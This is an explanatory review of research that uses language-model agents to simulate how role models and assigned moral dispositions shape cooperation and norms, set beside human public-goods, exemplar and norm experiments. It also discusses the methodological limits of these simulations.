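# Simulating how role models shape collective morality with language-model agents

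## What these simulations are and the theories they draw on

In simulations of collective morality, researchers place a group of software agents in an invented society and record whether the group comes to share standards of right conduct. Each agent is run by a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers give the agents different motives at the start. Some studies then add a role model, whose conduct the others can see, and check whether the group moves towards that conduct. The questions come mostly from social psychology and the methods from computer science.

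Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) built one such society, the Valley Tribe, in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*. Food is scarce there, and members can gather it, share it, form alliances, over-exploit the land or rob each other. Elder Yuri, an agent with high standing and cooperative starting beliefs, shares food and makes alliances. One of the followers, logged as reproductive_1, is prompted to care only about its own survival and reproduction. On the first day, this agent receives a bulletin of what the tribe has done. When prompted to rate Yuri, it attributes the elder's alliance to "a strong strategic mind". In its reflection at the end of the day, it writes that "Exploitation alone might lead to future isolation" and revises the numbers for how much it values cooperation, sharing, exploitation and robbery. The program stores these numbers and copies a line of the reflection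 into the prompts for the following days.

### How an agent works

"Reading" and "reflecting" here are steps in a program. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, and it keeps no record of earlier exchanges. An agent is a language model run in a loop with a profile, a memory and a set of permitted actions. The model inside the loop, which produces the agent's text and choices, is called the backbone model.

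*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding et al., 2024), a survey of the field, divides the usual agent design into profile, memory, planning and action. The profile describes who the agent is. Short-term memory holds the current scene and recent exchanges, while long-term memory holds past experience that the program can retrieve when it seems relevant. In the planning step, the model writes out the agent's intended action. The action itself is a choice the program can carry out. For example, if one agent gives another three units of food, the program updates both agents' stocks. The survey treats reflection as an operation on memory, in which the model condenses raw records into a more general summary and the program saves it for later prompts.

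Developers can build such an agent by training the model further or by prompting alone. The Valley Tribe uses prompting, so the backbone model is the same on day 30 as on day 1. Anything an agent "learns" in between is stored as text and a few numbers, and deleting them restores the original agent. This makes some questions easier to study with agents than with people, since an experimenter can't erase a volunteer's memory of the role model and repeat the month.

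Computer models of norms are much older than language models. The political scientist Robert Axelrod published a well-known one in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Each of its 20 players has two numerical traits, boldness and vengefulness. Each chance to cheat comes with a probability that any given player will notice, and a player cheats if its boldness exceeds that probability. Cheating earns the cheat 3 points and takes 1 from every other player. A player who notices punishes with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Punishment takes 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. High scorers leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random changes. Because punishers lose points, vengefulness tends to die out and cheating returns. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which players also punish those who notice cheating but don't punish it.

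Prietula and Conway (2009) rebuilt the model in *The Evolution of Metanorms*, and their results generally supported the original. But longer runs or slight changes to some of the parameters can produce the opposite outcome. Researchers know this because the rules are short and anyone can vary them one at a time.

A language-model agent's choice to share food comes from a network trained on an enormous body of human writing, including fables about generosity and papers about norms, rather than from a short set of explicit rules. The agent can therefore respond to events that Axelrod's players could not represent, such as a prophecy or an elder's change of heart, and it can give reasons for its choices in ordinary language. But those reasons are also generated text and may not describe what produced the choice. Changing the wording of a prompt may affect behavior as much as changing a payoff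 did in the older models, and it is harder to know which wordings to try.

### Norms, role models and assigned drives

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect of one another. If everyone in a valley shares food, the habit becomes a norm when people also think worse of someone who refuses. Collective morality is the set of norms about right conduct that a group's members share. Their expectations of each other are harder to measure than the values they have in common. For example, a log can show that seven agents each value generosity highly without showing that any of them expects it of the others.

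A role model, or exemplar, is an individual whose visible conduct others may adopt as a guide. Role models may lead people either to comply with a norm or to internalise it. Compliance lasts only while the situation rewards or demands it, whereas an internalised norm guides conduct even when the role model and the audience are absent.

An assigned drive is a motive or moral disposition that the experimenter writes into an agent's prompt. Papers often call these drives "intrinsic", as Liao and colleagues do, although a person's intrinsic motives come from within rather than from instructions. In the Valley Tribe, the selfish drive is a paragraph that ends, "Nothing matters to you but maximizing your own life span and reproduction times." If the experimenter replaces that paragraph, the agent no longer has the drive at the next prompt.

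The backbone model given that paragraph also has tendencies from its own training, which usually favours helpful and agreeable answers. So when a selfish agent becomes less selfish over a month, the cause may be the role model, or the trained tendencies may have outlasted the instruction to be selfish. A run without the role model helps to distinguish the two. According to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies of this kind, whether assigning a drive is a flaw depends on the research question: making most agents highly selfish spoils a study of how people in general treat a common fund, but it is legitimate in a study of how selfish individuals treat one.

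### Why people follow role models

Social learning theory, associated mainly with the psychologist Albert Bandura, holds that people learn by observing the consequences of other people's actions. Someone who sees an elder share food and gain allies comes to expect the same result from sharing, without trying it first. Bandura also distinguished learning an act from performing it. People learn many acts by watching but never perform them, because they lack the means or see no reason to.

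A second account concerns whom people choose to copy. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The Evolution of Prestige*, argue that natural selection favoured learners who could identify and copy the most successful people around them. Copying well requires time close to the expert, which learners gain through flattery and deference. That deference also helps newcomers choose whom to copy, since someone who cannot yet judge hunting can see whom the hunters treat with respect. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) distinguish three biases by the cues learners use. Learners with a skill bias copy people they have seen perform well, those with a success bias copy people who have accumulated signs of competence (wealth, ornaments, in one society bigger yams), and those with a prestige bias copy people to whom other learners attend. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige, which others confer freely,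 from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it.

In Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory, rewards matter less. People draw part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to, so they align their beliefs and conduct with the group's norms. They follow an elder because the elder represents those norms.

In *The Motivational Theory of Role Modeling*, Morgenroth, Ryan and Peters (2015) try to unify scattered research on role models. They say role models serve three functions: showing how something is done, showing that it is possible, and inspiring people to want it. They connect these functions to expectancy-value theory, in which motivation depends on how likely a person thinks success is (expectancy) and how much the person cares about it (value). In the simplest versions, motivation is the product of the two. A follower who values a cooperative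 life at 0.9 but puts the chance of succeeding at it at 0.1 has a motivation of 0.09. A role model who raises the expectancy to 0.5 lifts the motivation to 0.45 without changing how much the follower values that life, whereas inspiration changes the value itself.

The accounts come apart most usefully when something goes wrong with the role model. The predictions below follow from the logic of each theory.

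| Account | If the role model's conduct stops paying | If followers believe they could never do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Social learning | Copying fades along with the observed reward | People learn the act but have little reason to try it |
| Prestige | Copying survives a setback while others still defer, then moves to someone else | Deference buys no usable skill, so learners look for another model |
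| Group identity | Copying continues while the role model still stands for the group | Followers keep the group's norms even if the success is out of reach |
| Motivational theory | Expectancy falls, though inspiration may last | Followers admire the role model without changing |

The second column distinguishes identity theory from the other theories better than it distinguishes those theories from each other. Moral cases are more complicated because a role model can fail either materially or morally. An elder who goes hungry through generosity has failed materially, while one who takes up robbery and grows rich has failed only morally. In the second case, social learning from rewards predicts more robbery, whereas identity theory suggests anger or a split over what the group stands for.

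Morgenroth and colleagues wrote about ambitious personal goals, especially among members of stigmatised groups in settings such as education and work. Liao and colleagues extend this work to moral norms. The extension is less obvious than it looks, because almost anyone can share some food, whereas a student may think a physics career is unattainable.

### Measuring concern for others

Psychologists measure how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcomes under the name social value orientation, or SVO. The test by Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, has six main items. Each offers a range of ways to divide money between oneself and an unknown other, and the person marks a favourite. On one item, for example, keeping any amount x between 50 and 100 leaves the other person 150 − x. The score is an angle:

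SVO = arctan [(mean given to other − 50) / (mean kept for self − 50)]

A perfect altruist always picks whatever is best for the other person. Over the six items, this means choosing 50 for self and 100 for other three times, 85 for each twice, and 100 for self and 50 for other once, on an item where 50 is the most the other can get. The means are 70 for self and 86.67 for other. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 20 and 36.67, and the arctangent of 36.67/20 gives an angle of 61.39°. Someone who considers only their own payoff averages 92.5 for self and about 50 for other, which gives an angle close to zero. A competitor, who gives up some of their own payoff to stay ahead, has an angle of −16.26°. Murphy and colleagues class people above 57.15° as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists, and those below −12.04° as competitive.

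The measure is stable over time: among 46 people who took it twice, a week apart, the two angles correlated at 0.915. It predicts behaviour less well. In a separate group of 100, the angle correlated at 0.239 with cooperation in a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by defecting. In both studies, a lottery turned some choices into real payments, so generosity could cost participants money. The Valley Tribe's "SVO-style" score is named after this measure, but it is calculated by adding and subtracting values that agents state, and agents give up nothing to raise it.

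The public goods game puts the cost back. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m, a number greater than 1 and smaller than n, and divides it equally. Player i ends with

payoff of i = e − c(i) + (m/n) × (sum of all contributions)

With four players, 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 2, each token put in the pot becomes two, which are split equally among the players, so the giver gets back only half a token. Each player ends with 20 tokens if all four give everything and 10 if nobody gives. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each player receives 15, so the three givers end with 15 and the fourth player, who kept 10, ends with 25.

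A role model in this game would be a player who gives in full where others can see it. Anyone who gives less always ends the round with more than this player. An observer who copied the top earner would therefore copy someone who held back. If a group follows the full giver instead, its members must be responding to more than that round's earnings, perhaps to an expectation of later returns or to a norm.

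### Claims about AI agents and claims about people

Suppose a simulated tribe grows more cooperative after a generous elder joins it. This result could support a claim about AI, that populations of these agents move towards a cooperative role model under these conditions. It could also support a claim about people, with the agents as stand-ins for human followers. *The PIMMUR Principles* also distinguishes testing for a property of the AI itself from using language models as proxies for human behaviour. Many papers are meant to support both kinds of claim. Liao and colleagues, for example, present their work as a way to understand group dynamics and as guidance for designing AI systems that can join human groups.

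Both claims need internal validity, the assurance that the manipulation, and nothing else in the design, caused the result. One threat to it is demand characteristics, cues that reveal to participants what the experimenter expects. In the Valley Tribe, the prompt that asks agents to rate one another includes a sample answer: "They shared food even when low on resources. I admire that." An agent that then praises food-sharing may be responding to the elder or to the sample. If a comparison group without the elder receives the same prompt, the cue alone cannot explain a difference between the groups, but it may still increase praise for food-sharing in both.

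External validity is whether a result holds outside the study, which here means among people. Establishing it requires evidence from people facing a comparable choice. More runs or more backbone models are not enough, though repeating an experiment on several models does show how widely a claim about AI applies. Without evidence from people, a well-controlled simulation can still establish how its agents behave. But if the sample answer in the prompt caused that behavior, the simulation does not support a claim about the effect of role models, even among agents.

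## Experiments on role models in human groups

The best measurements of how a good example affects people come from a variant of the public goods game. In the standard game, all players decide how much to contribute at the same time. In the leader version, one player contributes first, and the others see the amount before making their own choices. The payoffs stay the same, so a player who cares only about money should still give nothing, whether leading or following. Experimenters usually pick the leader at random and keep everyone anonymous, so status, charm and expertise can't explain a difference between the two versions, though going first might.

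### Leading by example

Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) ran one of the standard versions of the experiment in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, published as a journal article in 2007. Groups of four played 16 rounds, with 14 groups in each condition. Players received 25 tokens a round, and each token in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member. The contribution figures come from *Leading-by-example*, a meta-analysis by Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023). Players without a leader gave 40.2% of their tokens on average. In groups with a fixed leader, the average was 52.4%, with leaders giving 61.1% and followers 49.5%.

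These averages imply that a player in a leaderless group ended a round with about 31.0 tokens. In groups with a leader, followers ended with 33.6 and the leader with 30.7. The leader's example therefore raised the group's earnings, but all of the gain went to the followers. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, found a similar pattern across the literature. Followers give about 79% of what the leader gives, and leaders usually do no worse than an average player in a game without one. This may be why few people volunteer to lead. When Güth and colleagues let groups decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, although groups with leaders did much better. Contributions rose further when the leader could exclude members, but followers under that threat may be giving only to avoid exclusion.

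Eisenkopf and Kölpin obtained the raw data of 14 experiments, 11 of which included a leaderless comparison. Across the 369 groups in those 11 experiments, having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points of the endowment, depending on the statistical controls. Part of that increase is the leader's own giving. In an experiment by Moxnes and van der Heijden, for example, the average contribution was 13.7% without a leader and 36.6% with one, but the leaders gave 84.7% and the followers only 24.6%. Followers therefore gave about 11 points more than people without a leader, less than half of the increase in the overall average.

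Followers also gave more when the leader gave more, by about 7 points for every 10, and gave less in the same proportion when the leader gave less. This slope probably overstates the leader's influence somewhat, because in a repeated game the leader also reacts to what the followers did in earlier rounds.

Having a leader raises contributions less reliably than the averages suggest. Yu and Kocher (2020) list several experiments in which the effect was weak or not statistically significant. In one of these, by Gürerk and colleagues, groups with a leader gave less than groups without one (48.8% against 56.3%). The effect may also be smaller in larger groups. The pooled estimates of Eisenkopf and Kölpin imply a gain of about 17 points in a group of three and almost none in a group of six. But few of the experiments used groups larger than four, and designs with larger groups often pay less per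 token contributed, so the comparison is weak. It is still a reason not to assume that one generous player can raise contributions in a large group.

Contributions in these games usually decline over the rounds. In the pooled data, they fell by about 0.9 points a round without a leader and 0.4 points with one, but this difference depends on a single study. When Eisenkopf and Kölpin left that study out, the difference was no longer significant, though groups with leaders still gave more overall. In all of these experiments someone leads in every round, so the results can't show whether followers would keep giving once the example stopped.

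### What followers learn from a leader

A follower who sees a leader contribute generously might feel obliged to return the favour, or might expect the other followers to be generous and want to match them. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, tried to separate these explanations by asking players what they expected. They put 96 students at the University of Erfurt into 24 groups of four for ten rounds, half of the groups with a leader and half without. The instructions referred to the leader only as the participant who decides first. In each round, followers saw the leader's contribution, estimated what the other two followers would give, and earned money for accurate estimates.

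In the first round, the leader's choice strongly affected both the estimates and the contributions. People who expected the same from others gave virtually the same amount with or without a leader. The leader therefore seems to have influenced contributions mainly by changing what followers expected of each other. Gächter and Renner call such leaders "belief managers" in the journal version, *Leaders as role models and ‘belief managers’ in social dilemmas* (2018).

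From the second round on, followers also considered what the other followers had given in the previous round. One extra token from them raised a follower's estimate by 0.52 tokens, compared with 0.37 for one extra token from the leader. Suppose a leader and all the followers have been giving 5 tokens out of 20 and the leader suddenly gives 15. A follower who had expected 5 tokens from the others would now expect between 8 and 9. Since followers give roughly what they expect, the next round will probably disappoint the leader, and leaders in this experiment tended to respond to disappointment by cutting back. A leader who starts by giving little can therefore hardly raise the group's contributions later.

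Over all ten rounds, followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leaders, and groups with a leader gave no more than groups without one (9.64 tokens on average against 10.24). With only 12 groups on each side and large differences between groups, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way. The result is therefore compatible with both no gain and the 11-point gain in the meta-analysis, although people sometimes cite it as a failure of leading by example.

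Who sets the example seems to matter a great deal outside the laboratory. In a field experiment, Jack and Recalde had either a local authority or a randomly selected member of the community contribute first to a public good. Authorities raised average giving, partly because they gave more themselves and partly because others followed them. A low contribution from an authority also made low contributions from others more likely. Randomly selected leaders had little effect on overall giving. This fits the prestige account, in which people watch those whom others already respect. However, authorities differ from their neighbours in wealth and power as well as in prestige, and the experiment could not assign these traits at random.

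### Attainable and extraordinary exemplars

Followers in a public goods game can immediately copy what the leader does. But moral exemplars in school lessons are often people like Mother Teresa, whom a pupil may admire without seeing how to follow their example. According to the motivational theory of role models, such an example should do little to raise a person's expectancy of success.

In *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 59 Korean undergraduates to three groups. Two groups read five stories about student volunteers, which differed only in the hours volunteered: at most 3 a week in the attainable version and at least 9 in the unattainable one. The researchers chose these hours after asking other students how much time they could give. For example, a tutor of disadvantaged children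 gave one hour a week in the attainable version and about 15 in the unattainable one. The third group read neutral news reports. Six weeks later, the participants reported their own volunteering, and the researchers checked the organisations they named.

Volunteering rose 0.73 standard deviations more among readers of the attainable stories than in the control group, a fairly large effect. The unattainable stories had no significant effect (0.32). The difference between the two kinds of story, which is the comparison in the paper's title, was not significant either (0.65, p = 0.17), but a second analysis, of whether people volunteered at all, did favour the attainable stories. The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because only the story groups wrote letters urging their friends to volunteer, and writing the letter may have caused some of the effect.

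The second experiment was completed by 107 pupils in four classes at a Seoul middle school. For eight weekly lessons, two classes discussed the good deeds of people they knew, such as relatives, friends and teachers, and the other two discussed famous figures. Afterwards, the classes that discussed people they knew reported more voluntary service overall (f = 0.22, a small to medium effect). The groups did not differ in how much they intended to volunteer, or in volunteering for charities. Pupils found the familiar people much easier to emulate, but those people were also closer to them socially, so either attainability or relevance could have produced the result. The school had formed the classes beforehand, and with only two per condition, one unusually keen class could also have produced the difference. Every class discussed exemplars, so the experiment does not support the idea that famous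 figures discourage pupils.

Han, Workman and colleagues found a similar effect on feelings in *Which moral exemplars inspire prosociality*. University students reported feeling more inspired after reading about the good deeds of a recent graduate of their own university than after reading about those of a famous exemplar. Feeling inspired is a weaker outcome than giving up one's time.

### Resentment of people who take a stand

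Someone who sets a good example can also make other people look bad. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four studies of how people respond to someone who refuses, on principle, to do something wrong. In one, participants who had made a speech against their own views disliked a person who had refused to make it. People who had not been asked to make the speech preferred the refuser to someone who had obeyed.

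*Do-gooder derogation* (2011) describes another of the studies in more detail. It used a line-up of burglary suspects in which the evidence pointed to the only African American. Participants rated a supposed earlier participant who had either accused this man or refused to choose anyone and called the task "offensive". Onlookers preferred the refuser, but participants who had just accused the man themselves disliked the refuser. A statistical analysis linked this dislike to their expectation that the refuser would disapprove of them. The dislike weakened when they first had a chance to affirm their own worth in some other way.

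Bystanders can therefore admire a role model for the same conduct that makes people who have already done the opposite hostile. Researchers could look for this in a simulated tribe by asking agents to rate a generous elder, then comparing the ratings from agents who have robbed others with the ratings from those who have not. An average over the whole tribe could hide the difference.

It is less clear how often such resentment appears in ordinary life. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe conflicting views in the literature on people who raise moral objections at work. Research on punishment, for example, suggests that an objection can win colleagues' approval by reaffirming values they share. Ratings of likeability also do not measure whether people follow someone's example. A participant who resents the refuser might still hesitate before the next accusation.

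### Cheats and committed minorities

Role models can also spread bad conduct, and their influence seems to depend on which group they belong to. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, gave students paid puzzles that they could cheat on. An actor working for the experimenters claimed to have finished impossibly fast and left with the full reward. Cheating increased when the actor appeared to be a fellow student and decreased when the actor wore a rival university's shirt. Both groups saw the actor cheat successfully, so learning that cheating pays cannot explain the difference, but social identity theory predicts it. Han and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people follow models from their own group.

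Gino and Ariely also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that its journal retracted in 2021, after other researchers found strong evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. The retraction doesn't show that anything was wrong with the 2009 experiment, but it is a reason for caution and makes an independent replication more valuable than usual.

A group can also change without a single role model, when several members hold out for something new. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola et al., 2018) studied this in ten online groups. Members met in changing pairs and earned money when both gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began to insist on a different one. They generally displaced the established name when they made up about a quarter of the group, and failed when their share was well below that.

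Everyone in this game wants to match and nobody cares which name wins, so a person who keeps meeting the new name will eventually earn more by switching to it. Sharing food is different because someone surrounded by generous people can still do better by keeping their own. Centola and colleagues expect the critical size to vary with the setting, so a quarter is a poor prediction of the critical size for a moral norm that requires people to give something up.

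### Regularities that a simulation can be tested against

- Followers match a role model only partly. This is the firmest of the findings. Both meta-analyses put followers at around 80% of the leader's contribution, though they draw on much the same literature. Agents that copy a generous player exactly are not behaving like the average human follower.
- The effect of an example may fade. The general decline in contributions is well established, but it is unsettled whether a leader slows it. A simulation could go further than these games by removing the role model and letting the group play on.
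- Attainable examples motivate people more than extraordinary ones. The evidence is suggestive: it comes mainly from one small experiment with a mixed result and four school classes.
- Some people resent a good example, especially if they have just done the opposite. The contrast with bystanders is fairly firm for laboratory ratings of other people, and much less so for conduct.
- People follow members of their own group more readily. For dishonesty this is tentative until others repeat the 2009 experiment.
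- A committed minority of about a quarter can overturn a convention. The evidence is good for arbitrary conventions, where matching pays, and doesn't extend to norms that demand a sacrifice.

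## Simulated societies with assigned moral dispositions but no designated role model

A simulated tribe may grow more generous even without an elder's example, because of the backbone model's training, because generous members outlive the others, or because members learn from each other. Simulations without a role model show how much change to expect from these causes.

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) built one of the most detailed of these societies, a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers with the same four moral types as the Valley Tribe. They conclude that cooperation is the central driver of survival. That result could come from the rules of the simulated world, how they defined the types, or the model's training.

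### A band of eight hunter-gatherers

Each run starts with eight agents, two of each type, aged 10 and with 20 health points. An agent dies when its health runs out or when it passes the age of 20. Health drains over time, and agents restore it by gathering plants or hunting. Gathering is safe. Hunting usually yields more, but agents lose 4 points when the prey fights back. Whoever strikes the final blow receives all the meat and decides whether to share it. Agents can also send messages, give health points away, rob and fight.

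An agent older than 4 with at least 12 points can have a child. The parent loses 10 points, and the child starts with about 3. Children inherit their parent's moral type exactly, and no agent can change type, whatever example others set. The moral makeup of the band therefore changes only through births and deaths, which makes the simulation useful for seeing the effect of selection alone.

The types follow the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of a circle of moral concern that expands from the self to kin and then to society:

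- Universal agents care about everyone and never rob or fight. If someone exploits them, they may stop cooperating with that agent but don't retaliate.
- Reciprocal agents help others "as long as they are reciprocal moral agents or universal moral agents".
- Kin-focused agents care for relatives and may rob or kill anyone else if it helps the family.
- Reproductive selfish agents want a long life and many children, but give the children nothing after birth. The prompt reads, "They are on their own."

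Zhou and colleagues wrote much more into the instructions given to all agents. They tell each agent that its success depends on how common its family is at the end. The agents' memory template has fields for whether a hunter shared fairly, whether the hunter was a free rider, and how to retaliate. Agents are supposed to start planning retaliation if three steps pass without a share. A second prompt then makes the model check that its answer is faithful to its moral type. So if the band punishes a hoarder, much of the idea came from the experimenters. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents are following instructions. They count only the population-level result as emergent, meaning which types survive under which conditions.

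### Which types survived

In the baseline setting, food is plentiful, agents can see each other's moral type, and they have two social rounds, for messages and gifts, before each round of hunting and gathering. Three variations halve the food, cut the social rounds to one, or hide the moral types. Zhou and colleagues ran the baseline eight times and each variation four times, for 80 steps a run. The table below gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end. Several types can survive the same run. Numbers in brackets are inferred from the labels on the plots of individual runs, and are given only where they differ.

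| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 (3) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One social round | 4 | 2 | 3 (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 (0) | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 (11) | 10 (6) | 8 | 4 |

The mismatch affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable. If the labels are right, reciprocal agents survived in fewer runs than kin-focused ones. The labels also fit better with the appendix, where Zhou and colleagues explain why reciprocal morality fails when agents have only one social round.

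Selfish agents did worst overall, but not in every setting. In the baseline they survived as often as reciprocal agents, and in two of the variations they outlasted kin-focused agents. According to the labels, universal agents survived without selfish ones in ten runs, and the reverse happened in three. If the two types were equally likely to survive, a split at least that lopsided would still occur about one time in eleven. The evidence against selfishness is therefore suggestive, and more runs would have helped and were affordable at roughly $38 each in model fees.

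The baseline result also fits awkwardly with the claim that cooperation wins, because kin-focused agents did best, partly by exploiting others' generosity. According to Zhou and colleagues, these agents accepted help from universal agents and joined group hunts, then put their surplus into their own children. Once a family was large enough, its members could live by helping one another. This is a narrow kind of cooperation, and it is what these agents were prompted to do.

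### Why selfish agents died out

Zhou and colleagues highlight what they call self-purging, in which selfish agents attack each other. In one run with scarce food, a selfish agent reasoned that the only other selfish agent was "same type, most dangerous". It attacked on the second step, cutting its rival's health from 20 points to 14, and attacked again in later rounds. The rival never hit back and spent its turns proposing hunts to the more cooperative agents, who ignored it. At the start, a reciprocal agent had proposed eliminating both selfish agents. A kin-focused agent killed the rival at step 10, and the others killed the first attacker at step 15.

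The selfish prompt doesn't name other selfish agents as enemies, so self-purging is one of the better candidates for behaviour that the experimenters did not write. It is still close to what they did write, because the prompt permits fighting and the shared instructions measure success by the size of one's family, which makes everyone outside it a competitor. It's also unclear how much self-purging matters. In the preprint version, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe killings between agents as rare and present self-purging as an additional observation from the scarce-food setting, while the conference version presents it as one of two central mechanisms. Yet selfish agents died out in all four runs with hidden types, where they had no labels to identify each other's type.

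Parenting may be a simpler explanation. A newborn has about 3 health points and, according to Zhou and colleagues, cannot survive without gifts, usually from its parent. Selfish agents have instructions not to give any. The experimenters modelled this type on animals such as many fish, which produce large numbers of young and don't care for them. That strategy requires offspring that take little energy to produce, but here each birth uses 10 points out of a maximum of 40, and agents rarely had more than two children unless food was abundant. A selfish family would therefore be at a disadvantage even if everyone else treated it kindly. One way to test this is to start newborns with enough health to feed themselves. If selfish families still died out, the cause would more likely be their conflicts with others.

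Having a child could leave a kin-focused agent with too few points to survive. In one run with a single social round, a kin-focused parent had a child and dropped from 15 points to 5. It gave the child 2 points, failed to find enough plants, and starved. The child died soon afterwards, although nobody had attacked either of them.

The world may reward group hunting less than the agents believe. Zhou and colleagues tell them that prey have around 13 health points and that killing one in a single round usually takes about four hunters. But the published list of baseline settings gives prey an average of 5 points. An ordinary agent has a physical ability of 6 and the prey 4, so the chance of landing a blow is

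0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 × tanh((6 − 4) / 5) ≈ 0.75

and a successful blow does 6 points of damage. If the list is right, and no other setting makes prey tougher, a lone hunter can usually kill an animal with one good blow. Some of the cooperation in the band would then come from what the prompt says about hunting rather than from hunting itself.

In a separate run with only selfish agents, the population boomed and then nearly died out. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of joint hunting when plants ran short. Neglect of children and attacks on rivals would have the same effect, so the run does little to distinguish between the explanations.

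### The cost of judging others

The second mechanism concerns trust. A reciprocal agent has to work out who deserves help, which takes time in a short life, and it may judge wrongly, whereas a universal agent does not need to make this judgment. Because a universal agent also refuses to rob or fight, others cannot easily mistake it for a threat, so it may gain a good reputation faster. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why universal agents survived all four runs with hidden types, while reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative neighbours for selfish ones.

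The same explanation predicts that universal agents do best when agents have little time to talk. Universal agents survived 2 of those runs. Reciprocal agents survived 3 according to the published totals but 1 according to the labels, so whether the prediction held depends on the disputed counts.

Selfish agents could pass as cooperative for a while when types were hidden. In the run that Zhou and colleagues describe, two selfish founders joined in group life without sharing, robbed weaker agents, and left children behind. By about step 55, other agents' memories held enough evidence against the two families that they stopped hunting with them, and the children starved. (The timing is puzzling. The founders die of old age around step 33, although agents who start at 10 and live to 20 should last about ten steps. The case studies may count rounds rather than steps.)

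People who follow a role model also have to judge whether an elder is generous or only seems so. In the baseline, the program gives agents labels of each other's character that are guaranteed to be accurate, which people don't have. Labeling a simulated role model as good therefore removes much of the problem that, in the prestige account, learners solve by watching whom others respect.

Two smaller experiments show how agents use these labels. In the first, Zhou and colleagues paired agents of each type at three levels of strength, 144 pairings in all, and recorded who invited whom to hunt. Universal agents invited everyone. The other types preferred universal and reciprocal partners, but kin-focused agents chose universal agents less often than reciprocal ones. The reason these agents gave was that a universal agent might spread its time over too many other hunts.

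The second experiment tested whether an agent would give health points to another agent close to death. Agents were more likely to help relatives, even when the givers were universal agents, which are prompted to care about everyone. The dying agent's moral type made no significant difference, which is surprising for reciprocal givers because their instructions tie their help to the other agent's type. The model's trained helpfulness may have outweighed the assigned disposition when a life was at stake, though the experiment does not test this directly.

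### What the robustness checks cover

Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline on three backbone models, eight runs each. Kin-focused agents won most often with all three, taking 6 runs with GPT-5-mini, 7 with Qwen-3.5 and 5 with Kimi-K2.5. They also did best when the simulation started with 16 agents instead of 8, though in only two of four runs. These checks strengthen the kin-focused result, but they don't cover scarce food, limited talk or hidden types, the settings where universal and reciprocal agents are supposed to have the advantage.

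In another set of checks, a separate language model read the agents' behaviour and tried to identify their moral type, with an average score of 0.89 out of 1. The score fell to 0.78 without the agents' long-term memory, 0.82 without planning, 0.84 without the reflection step, and 0.67 without all three. Two rewordings of the prompts gave 0.87 and 0.86. These scores measure only how recognisable the types are, so a rewording could leave the scores high and still change which types survive. High scores also raise a concern, because they mean that the agents behave much as their prompts tell them to.

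### Fishing from a shared lake

The hunter-gatherers cannot revise their morals. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, study agents that can. Their villagers fish from one lake, an example of a common-pool resource: anyone can draw on it, and overuse destroys it. A villager's catch depends on effort and on how many fish are left. After each round the stock grows by

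r × (fish left) × (1 − (fish left) / 300)

where 300 is the most the lake can hold. Growth is greatest when the lake is half full. At that point a poor lake (r = 0.2) regains 15 fish a round and a rich one (r = 0.6) regains 45, which for ten villagers is 1.5 or 4.5 fish each. The language-model agents never see these formulas. Gupta and colleagues wanted them to infer the consequences of their choices, because a model might otherwise recall a textbook answer.

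They first built a version with simple rule-following agents, which copy successful peers directly. An agent meets another at random and adopts its effort, its readiness to monitor others and its preferred catch limit with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ × (the other's payoff − own payoff)))

where δ sets how strongly success attracts imitators. With equal payoffs the chance of copying is one half, and if δ times the difference is 2, the chance is 88%. This version reproduces some patterns known from research on people. For example, cooperation decays faster once punishment stops. But that supports the rule-based villagers, not the language-model ones, which do no direct copying. They see how much effort the other villagers made and how well they are doing, and the model decides what to conclude.

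The experimenters give each language-model villager a one-line starting maxim. Altruistic ones include "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones include "Take as much as you can before others do". In every round, the model chooses an effort between 0 and 1 and may name someone to punish. Then, in response to events, it rewrites its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community. The villagers vote on the proposals, and the program pastes the winning text into everyone's prompts for the next round.

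Gupta and colleagues measured how many rounds a village lasted before the fish ran out or the first villager starved, up to a limit of 50. A run can therefore end early because villagers catch too few fish as well as too many.

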